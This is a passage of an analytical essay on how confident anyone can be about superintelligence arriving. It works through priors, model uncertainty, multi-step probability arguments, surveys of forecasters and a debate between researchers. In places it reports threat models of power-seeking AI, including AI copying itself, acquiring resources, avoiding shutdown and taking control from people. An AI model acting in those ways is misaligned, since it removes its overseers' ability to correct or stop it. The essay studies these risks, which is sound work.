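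Good evidence can still overcome a low prior. The chance of any particular set of lottery numbers may be one in tens of millions, yet people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning numbers, because it would be very unlikely to print those numbers if others had come up. Default scepticism also applies more to some claims about superintelligence than to others. History gives good reason to doubt that the next few years will be the most eventful ever, but much less reason to doubt that engineers will build something, given unlimited time.

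Tom Davidson (2021) tried to work out a prior for AGI in a report for Open Philanthropy on what he calls semi-informative priors. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI.

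Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the following year would be 1/66. The chance of another 16 years without AGI would be 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

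He rejected this answer because in 1956, when *n* was zero, the rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If that chance is 1 in *N*, then in his preferred version the annual chance after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*). At 1 in 300, 64 years of failure reduce the annual chance only to 1 in 364, because someone who expected AGI to be hard learns little from its absence.

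To choose the first-year chance, he looked at four reference classes. The last column below applies his formula to each, counting years since 1956.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Implied chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 9% |
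| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% |

Davidson also ran versions that counted researchers' work and computing power instead of years. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

Davidson points out most of the method's weaknesses himself. He calls his arguments from reference classes fairly weak, and thinks the class with the best data, mathematical conjectures, is the least relevant. A commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the report, objects that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial", so its probability is meaningless. Davidson answers that the trials needn't be real. The framework is a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI will take, and he argues that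 the results depend on those guesses.

There is also no rule for choosing between reference classes when an event has no precedent. A sceptic can group the prediction of superintelligence with earlier predictions of imminent upheaval, nearly all of which failed, while a believer can group superintelligence with abilities such as flight, which evolution produced first and engineers later surpassed. Each class leaves out what the other side considers most important. Using several classes, as Davidson did, makes the choice less arbitrary, but the forecaster still has to decide how relevant each one is.

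His 8% is a prior that deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become. To get from 8% to 95%, someone would need evidence that is about 220 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If events since 2021 are 50 times as likely, the 8% becomes 81%. If they are only 10 times as likely, it becomes 47%. Someone who started from 8% could therefore now be fairly confident of AGI by 2036 and still be well short of near-certainty. Superintelligence by that date would be even less likely.

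Very strong evidence makes the prior almost irrelevant. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, people who started at 1% and 50% would both be at least 99% sure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that science exists partly to produce evidence like this, since people will never agree on subtle questions about priors. But science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

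Arrhenius shows that a person can be right long before the evidence convinces everyone. But his example is a selected one, because people remember the early believers whose ideas succeeded. Someone who claims 99% today must therefore rely either on a fairly high prior, which others may reject, or on evidence strong enough to overcome a low one.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an argument concludes that something is 99% likely, that figure assumes the argument itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

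P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument gives superintelligence a 99% chance, the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and the chance of superintelligence if it is unsound is 50%. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 94%, so the chance of being wrong rises from 1% to about 6%. This doubt about the argument, often called model uncertainty, makes much less difference to a moderate estimate. With the same inputs, a 70% estimate would fall only to 68%.

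Ord and his co-authors wrote about tiny risks of enormous disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. In their example, a report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They note that doubt about an argument also lowers very high probabilities, just as it raises very low ones.

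Flawed arguments are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Arguments about superintelligence depend on science that is much less settled, so 10% is a low estimate of the chance that one has a serious flaw.

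An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. In the case for an intelligence explosion, the theory is that more research effort produces better AI in a regular way. The model is a specific equation with a specific value of *r*, and the calculations derive dates from that equation. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance given the theory, and the calculations a 98% chance of being correct, the argument has about an 84% chance of being sound. An argument that gives its conclusion a 99% probability would then justify a credence of only about 91%, again assuming the conclusion has a 50% chance of being true if the argument is unsound.

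A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so a person's credence should also depend on what they would believe if the argument failed. Someone who would fall to 10% instead of 50% if the 90%-reliable argument failed should have a credence of 90%. If they would still be at 80% for other reasons, their credence should be 97%. People who agree about an argument can therefore reach different credences because they disagree about how likely its conclusion would be without it.

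A second, independent argument can remove much of the remaining doubt. If each argument has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. If either one would be enough to justify 99%, having both can justify about 98.5%. But two arguments that share a hidden assumption can fail together. For example, the argument that the brain is a machine and the argument that evolution produced intelligence both assume that intelligence comes from physical processes. That assumption is very secure, but the second argument gives no further reason to believe it.

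### Multiplying down and multiplying up

If superintelligence by some date requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of all six is 26% (0.8⁶). A credence of 95% would require an average of about 99.1% for each step.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the scenario into six premises, beginning with the claim that such systems will be feasible to build. The probabilities he assigned in the April 2021 report multiplied to about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%. He was estimating the risk of catastrophe, not the arrival of superintelligence, but the same arithmetic and objections apply to any claim broken into steps.

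Yudkowsky thinks the method itself is faulty. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

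Silver's low starting number may have been reasonable, but Yudkowsky thinks he erred by judging the later stages without imagining how much he would have learned if Trump had passed the earlier ones. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so the more stages they list, the lower the combined probability falls. Some stages may also be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had made his sixth stage. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this "doomed methodology".

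An example shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose someone thinks AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each of six steps has a 98% chance of success if it is easy and a 62% chance if it is hard. Each step, taken alone, then has an 80% chance. The chance that all six succeed is about 47%, rather than the 26% we would get by treating the steps as independent, because success at one step is evidence that progress is easy. After five successes, the sixth step should have a chance of about 95%.

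This is a reason to multiply conditional probabilities rather than stop multiplying. A chain of necessary steps is less likely than any one of them, and someone who skips the multiplication can easily overlook a weak step. Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection and replied that using very few premises can hide how much has to be true for the conclusion to hold. He also wrote a version with three premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the two versions. He accepted that his figure was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false.

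Nate Soares used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His odds were around 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he suspected this was too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's total for the same three premises was about 5%, so the gap comes from their different views about AI rather than the number of steps. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah used his own numbers in the six-step version and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%.

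Soares's first number, the most relevant to superintelligence, was only 85%. This was his credence that by 2070 people would be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He went no higher even though he expected this to end in disaster and the AI didn't have to be superintelligent. He said that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected.

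An estimate can also depend on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland complains that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers towards low estimates, because it asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe and not what must go right to reach safety. Similarly, a sceptic about superintelligence can list six things that must happen for it to arrive by 2040, while a believer can list six obstacles that must all hold to prevent that, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that they have only a 26% chance of all holding. Anyone who breaks down a claim should therefore break down its opposite too, and check that the two totals add up to 100%.

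Extra routes to superintelligence can raise its probability, unlike extra steps, because only one route has to succeed. Four independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance that at least one succeeds, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. If there is a 6% chance of an obstacle that would block every route, the total can't reach 95% however many routes there are.

The writer TFD describes a matching error in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. When several outcomes exclude one another, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their separate chances, so small overestimates add up. If six outcomes each have a true chance of 10%, the total is 60%, but someone who puts each at 16% will get 96%. TFD notes that people rarely do this sum openly. They more often call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the listener to assume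 that the total is high.

### Overdetermination and purple whales

Confident people often reply that their conclusion is overdetermined, meaning it would still follow if several of their arguments failed. People who are about 98% sure that superintelligence would be catastrophic, for example, argue that making it safe looks extremely hard, that even if it is fairly easy, the companies' plans are poor, and that even if the plans are good, the most reckless company may not follow them. The argument that there are many builders of superintelligence and several routes to it takes the same form.

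Overdetermination is a legitimate way to reach a high credence. If three independent arguments each have a 70% chance of establishing a conclusion, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them does. But someone who came up with all three may have made the same mistake in each. If there is a 10% chance of such a mistake, and it would reduce their credence to 50%, the 97% drops to about 93%. Claims of overdetermination are therefore most convincing when the arguments rely on different kinds of evidence.

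Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that a contested question calls for a middling probability. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Authors could fill one book with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the probability about 50%. The prediction is unlikely because it is so specific.

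They use the example to argue that good outcomes from superintelligence are too narrow a target to expect. The same reasoning gives different answers for different claims about its arrival. "Superintelligence will arrive in 2029" is a fairly narrow target, and so is "Researchers will keep trying for centuries and every method will fail". "Superintelligence will arrive at some point, if people keep trying" is broad. Still, narrowness is only a starting point, because some very specific predictions, such as the time of the next solar eclipse, are almost certain. The whale example shows that disagreement alone can't justify 50%, but not that 99% is right.

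### How much confidence can untested reasoning earn?

Empiricists doubt that anyone can reach high confidence about superintelligence by reasoning alone. David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience. In his essay "Of Commerce", he warned that a man making plans should not connect too long a chain of consequences, because "something is sure to happen that will disconcert his reasoning." Nobody has observed a superintelligence, or an AI that improved itself until it became one.

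The formula of Ord and colleagues can express this objection as a low probability that the argument is sound. If long, untested arguments about the future turn out to be sound 60% of the time, and someone would hold a credence of 50% if the argument were unsound, then an argument for 99% should leave them at only about 79%. The 60% is invented, and nobody has good data on the real figure. But Yudkowsky's confident forecast of 2001, which relied on his own untested ideas about how to build AI, suggests that it may not be high.

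Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own report. He wrote that its general picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He tried to include this doubt in his probabilities, but said this was difficult.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless", in a video quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). She argues that believers expect machines to build smarter machines, but nobody can say exactly what operations this would require, and anyone who could would already have built such machines. Olle Häggström replies that this argument proves too much, because it would mean people could never predict any technology they couldn't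 already build. He compares it to the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age thinker who could predict the wheel would already know how to build one.

Häggström is right about this argument. DeepMind's engineers couldn't have explained how to beat Lee Sedol at Go, but they built a program that learned how. Developers can sometimes set up a search for a solution without knowing what it will find. Hattiangadi's scepticism about 2030 could still be justified on other grounds, but it has little bearing on whether superintelligence will ever arrive.

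We can also be more confident in an argument when experience has tested its parts. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb without test-firing the design first, because physicists had already measured the reactions it depended on. Experience supports some parts of the case for superintelligence. Brains exist, machines have surpassed the best humans at many particular tasks, and there is some evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. But nobody has seen the speed-up continue through many generations of AI without people doing much of the work. The empiricist objection is therefore a strong one against confident claims about how fast superintelligence will come, but it gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible.

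### "Ever" and "by 2030"

The same beliefs about AI progress can justify very different credences, depending on the period they cover. Suppose that, if development continues, superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't already arrived. Its chance of arriving in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is then about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Over fifty years the chance is 92%, and over a century it is 99.4%.

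But nobody knows that the annual chance is 5%, and it might be zero. Superintelligence could be physically impossible, or so difficult that people would never find a way to build it. If someone gives these possibilities a combined 5% chance, their credence that superintelligence will ever arrive can't exceed 95%, however long the research goes on. In his report, Davidson similarly gave an initial weight of 10% to 20% to AGI never arriving, which would limit a credence in "ever" to between 80% and 90%. Evidence that AGI is possible can raise that limit. Going from 90% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 2, while going from 90% to 99% takes 11.

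Missed dates should lower confidence that superintelligence will ever arrive, but only slowly at first. If the person with a 5% doubt reaches the end of 2030 without superintelligence, their credence that it will ever arrive should fall from 95% to about 94%. After fifty years without it, their credence should be about 59%.

The table puts both claims through the other tools. The numbers are illustrations, and each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

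| | Ever, if development continues | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Superintelligence is possible (99%); people find a way to build it (98%) | Development continues (90%); AI takes over AI research early enough (70%); progress then speeds up enough (70%); the result greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all tasks in time (70%) |
| All steps succeed | 97% | 31% |
| Chance that the argument is sound | 95% | 80% |
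| Credence if it is unsound | 70% | 10% |
| Final credence | 96% | 27% |

The first claim assumes that development continues, so it leaves out the political risk. A slow route to superintelligence would also make it true, and most of the obstacles that critics describe would only cause delay. The second claim has a deadline, so any long delay would make it false. Other routes might add a few percentage points to the 27%, but even someone who gave each of the four steps 90% would reach only 66% before allowing for mistakes in the argument. Reaching 95% would require an average of almost 99% per step.

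If the chance that people find a way to build superintelligence is 90% instead of 98%, the final credence falls from 96% to 88%. Near-certainty that superintelligence will ever be built therefore depends mostly on ruling out the possibility that it could exist but is too hard for people and their machines to build. The abilities AI has already gained are good evidence against that possibility, though they can't exclude a barrier that nobody has reached yet.

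Someone at 27% for 2030 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 50 to reach 95%, and about 270 to reach 99%. Such evidence could appear before the deadline. If AI ran a leading company's research without human help for several generations of models, and each generation arrived faster than the last, a ratio of 50 would be reasonable. METR's assessment of Anthropic is much weaker evidence, because people were still doing the most important parts of the work.

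## What do the confident and the doubtful disagree about?

Two people can follow every rule of probability and still disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is by 2035. They may disagree about facts, such as whether AI will soon do all of a company's research, or about effects, such as how much that would speed up progress. They may also use the same words for different things. The few studies of this question suggest that confident and doubtful people largely agree that very capable AI will arrive, disagree more about how fast it will improve, and disagree most about what it will do to people.

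Conditional forecasts can separate a dispute about facts from a dispute about causes. Suppose Ann gives a 90% chance that AI takes over AI research by 2030, and Ben gives 20%. Both think superintelligence by 2035 has an 80% chance if this happens and 10% if it doesn't. Ann's overall credence is then 73% and Ben's is 24%, but if AI does take over the research, both will move to 80%. Suppose instead that Ben agrees with Ann's 90% but thinks superintelligence by 2035 would have only a 25% chance even with automated research. His overall credence is still about 24%, but if AI does take over the research, Ann will move to 80% and Ben to 25%, leaving them slightly further apart than before.

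### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the other questions were about how capable AI would become.

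Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also met an opponent by video, and each had to summarise the other's views.

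Hardly anyone changed their forecast much. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for their opponents closely matched the opponents' own. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. They may have been right, since someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

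The participants and organisers also proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's minds, and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

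Arithmetic explains part of this. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, so someone at 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about whether researchers would learn to make AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI that actually sought power. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because peers would be reacting to new information, rather than because people conform, but the study didn't separate the two explanations.

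### Powerful AI this century, but human control until 2450

The groups barely differed on whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. AI with that level of ability would fall short of superintelligence. Some sceptics expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still need humans.

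The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The typical sceptic therefore expected AI to be better than people at nearly all valuable mental work within the century, but people to remain in charge for about 350 years afterwards. A sceptic could hold both views by doubting that AI will become superintelligent soon after reaching the human level, or by doubting that superintelligence would bring power. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to gain power. The first doubt was evidently common, since Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI is far beyond humans in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement.

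Over a thousand years, even the two groups' forecasts of harm were similar. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole period, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to views that people held before they thought about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Neither starting point is foolish, and a benchmark result couldn't refute either one.

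The study is small. Each group had eleven people, so its median is one person's forecast. The institute also chose people because they disagreed about catastrophe, so the size of that gap doesn't show how far researchers in general disagree. It didn't choose them for their views on when powerful AI would arrive, so their agreement on that question is more informative.

### Would automated research triple the pace?

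In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the same institute, that addressed the case for an intelligence explosion more directly. The two organizations asked eight experts on forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

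| What forecasters assumed | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption about month-long projects shrinks the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that most of the disagreement would be resolved by seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects, which would make it a dispute about facts. But nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, perhaps because many of the experts already expected AI to reach this level. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if AI could do a month of research better than people, so they did not take it for granted that automated research leads to an explosion. The deadline explains some of their doubt, because it leaves little time for a feedback loop to start.

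The experts and superforecasters disagreed more when they were asked to assume more capable AI. Assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected that by 2027.

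The survey also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. For each event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but this didn't close the gap. Much of the dispute is therefore about what faster AI progress would cause.

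Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, but the superforecasters were split on this, so people who gave different answers may have been imagining different machines. The exact medians are not robust, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. All of the experts also had some experience of forecasting AI trends, so they weren't typical AI researchers.

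### Laboratories and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine from universities. Seventeen described much the same path, in which coding assistants gradually become able to do research on their own. Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to get there, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove.

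The interviewees named obstacles familiar from the case against a fast intelligence explosion. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student said this might be hard to fix because a few research ideas matter enormously, even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot them, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

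The interviewees explained the split in several ways. One who had left a leading company said that people inside remember the objections others raised two and four years earlier, and that these "just turned out to be false". A professor said that in universities, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies need to impress investors.

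If company researchers are more confident because they see new models first, academics should become as confident once they can use those models, but if the gap exists because believers choose to work at the companies, it should last. Repeating the interviews now, after more than a year of rapid progress, would help to show which explanation matters more.

The split had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and a researcher at a leading company rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the interviewees' positions into categories, and didn't measure whether a second human coder would have identified the same themes.

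### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast released on 27 November 2026, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%.

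Both men thought this difference wasn't huge. They also agreed that society needs a workable plan either way, and that antagonising China now is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

Kokotajlo cleared up some of the apparent disagreement by correcting Patel's description of his view. Patel had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think everyone would probably be dead by then. He thinks people will probably lose control to AI with the wrong goals unless the companies slow down substantially. Patel had left out that condition and described losing control as death.

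The remaining dispute was mostly about cause and effect. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much each of them believed in a "software-only singularity", in which the software feedback loop produces about ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence and gave this scenario a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

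Kokotajlo's argument has more steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would soon disappear.

Even a credence just above 50% requires fairly high confidence in each step. For example, a 75% chance of automated research in time and a 70% chance that it leads to an explosion would give 53%. Erdil could reach 20% by accepting the 75% and lowering the chance that automation leads to an explosion to 27%, or by accepting the 70% and lowering the chance of automation to 29%. His emphasis on the feedback loop suggests he mostly doubts that automation would lead to an explosion. But he may also expect automation to come later, since Patel gives Erdil's median date for "full automation" as 2040. That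 date may refer to the whole economy, including physical work, in which case it is only weak evidence of when he expects AI research to be automated.

Erdil's timelines may have shortened. Patel's earlier interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu opened with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". It is hard to be sure, because AGI and full automation may be different milestones.

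They also disagreed about how well AIs far more powerful than today's would treat people, and whether it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Those disagreements could explain why one of them is more frightened, but not why he expects superintelligence sooner.

### What 2027 could show

Patel ended by asking for predictions. Erdil expects that by next year AI will beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both predictions come true, that won't do much to show whether he or Kokotajlo is right, because Kokotajlo should expect at least that much progress.

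| By the end of 2027 | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI does all the research at a leading company, and progress becomes many times faster without a matching increase in chips | Kokotajlo, strongly |
| AI does all the research for many months, but progress becomes only a little faster | Erdil, strongly |
| People still do the most important research | Erdil, weakly |
| AI beats every game on Steam and robots fold laundry | Neither |

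The third result would be weak evidence because Kokotajlo thinks it nearly as likely as not. Suppose he gives automated research in 2027 a 55% chance and Erdil gives it 20%. If it doesn't happen, the result would favour Erdil by 80 to 45, or about 1.8 to 1. Kokotajlo could reasonably lower his confidence a little and wait for 2028.

Patel also writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which is stronger than what Kokotajlo said about automated research. If superintelligence can only come after research is automated, Kokotajlo must give it a lower probability of arriving by the end of 2027 than he gives automation, and that probability may well be under 50%.

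Before any of these results arrives, people will look for earlier signs, and may interpret them differently. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete is a popular measure, but Lifland and colleagues point out that nobody knows what length would show that AI can replace a company's programmers. People also disagree about whether the trend will steepen, so two forecasters can accept every measurement so far and still expect very different dates. Lifland's group now prefers to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtract one, and project how quickly the result doubles. If programmers now work three times as fast, the figure is 2, and doubling it to 4 would mean they work five times as fast. Someone with Erdil's doubts could accept this forecast too, and still deny that faster programming will set off an explosion.

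Outsiders may not see the best evidence. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected that companies with AI that can speed up research would keep it for internal use. Their most common reason was that selling it would help competitors.

### Facts, causes and words

The size of a disagreement is easier to judge in odds than in percentage points. Dividing the more confident side's odds by the less confident side's gives the likelihood ratio of the evidence needed to move the less confident side to the other's view.

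| Claim | More doubtful side | More confident side | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% (concerned) | 90% (sceptics) | 1.2 |
| AI progress becomes three times as fast before 2029 | 8% (superforecasters) | 20% (experts) | 2.9 |
| Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% (Erdil) | Above 50% (Kokotajlo) | More than 4 |
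| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% (sceptics) | 32% (concerned) | 47 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics) | 20% (concerned) | 208 |

The rows come from different people and years, and the institute selected for the very large gap in the last one. Still, they show that people who argue fiercely about AI can nearly all agree that it will outperform humans at most mental work this century. Even on an explosion before 2029, Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence about four times as likely in a world where the explosion happens as in one where it doesn't.

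Disputes about facts matter most in the short term. The superforecasters in METR's pilot moved close to the experts once they assumed that AI could do a month of research, so much of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration should disappear if AI reaches that level. Disputes about words are common but fairly easy to resolve. Kokotajlo corrected Patel in a few sentences, and researchers can ask survey respondents what they think "threefold acceleration" implies before asking how likely it is.

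At least among people who have studied the subject, the largest part of the remaining disagreement is about cause and effect. They disagree about whether automated research would keep speeding itself up, and whether AI that outperforms people at most work would soon become far more capable than they are. More argument probably won't settle either question, since eight weeks of it changed hardly anyone's mind. Automating the research at a leading company would test the first directly, by showing whether the research then kept speeding up.

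## How far should anyone move towards those who disagree?

After eight weeks of argument in 2023, sceptics and worried researchers understood each other's reasons and still disagreed. At least one side had probably misjudged the evidence or started from the wrong assumptions, but neither could tell which. Some philosophers and economists think that people in this position should move a long way towards each other. If they are right, near-certainty about superintelligence is hard to justify while many informed people disagree, however good the argument seems to the person making it.

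### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree if three conditions hold. Both must update their credences by Bayes' rule. They must share a prior, so that they would believe the same thing if they had the same information. And their credences must be common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

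The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) explain the proof in *Are Disagreements Honest?* Suppose Mary and John have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Mary gives superintelligence by 2040 a 90% chance and John gives it 50%. In every possible situation where this is common knowledge, Mary has some information that supports 90%. So someone with the same prior who knew only that one of these situations was real should also say 90%. By the same reasoning about John, that person should say 50%. But the same prior and information can't produce two different credences, so the disagreement is impossible.

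Under the theorem, people who learn each other's estimates can end up agreeing on a probability far from the average of the two. In his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, quotes an example from Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed and both land heads. Two people each see a different coin, and each says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%, so each can work out that the other saw heads, and both raise their estimate to 100%.

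Real people don't meet Aumann's conditions, but Cowen and Hanson report that later researchers relaxed most of them. People needn't be perfect reasoners, or sure that they heard each other correctly. They don't need to talk forever either, since Scott Aaronson showed that after two Bayesians exchange about a thousand bits of information, they have less than a 10% chance of still disagreeing by more than 10%.

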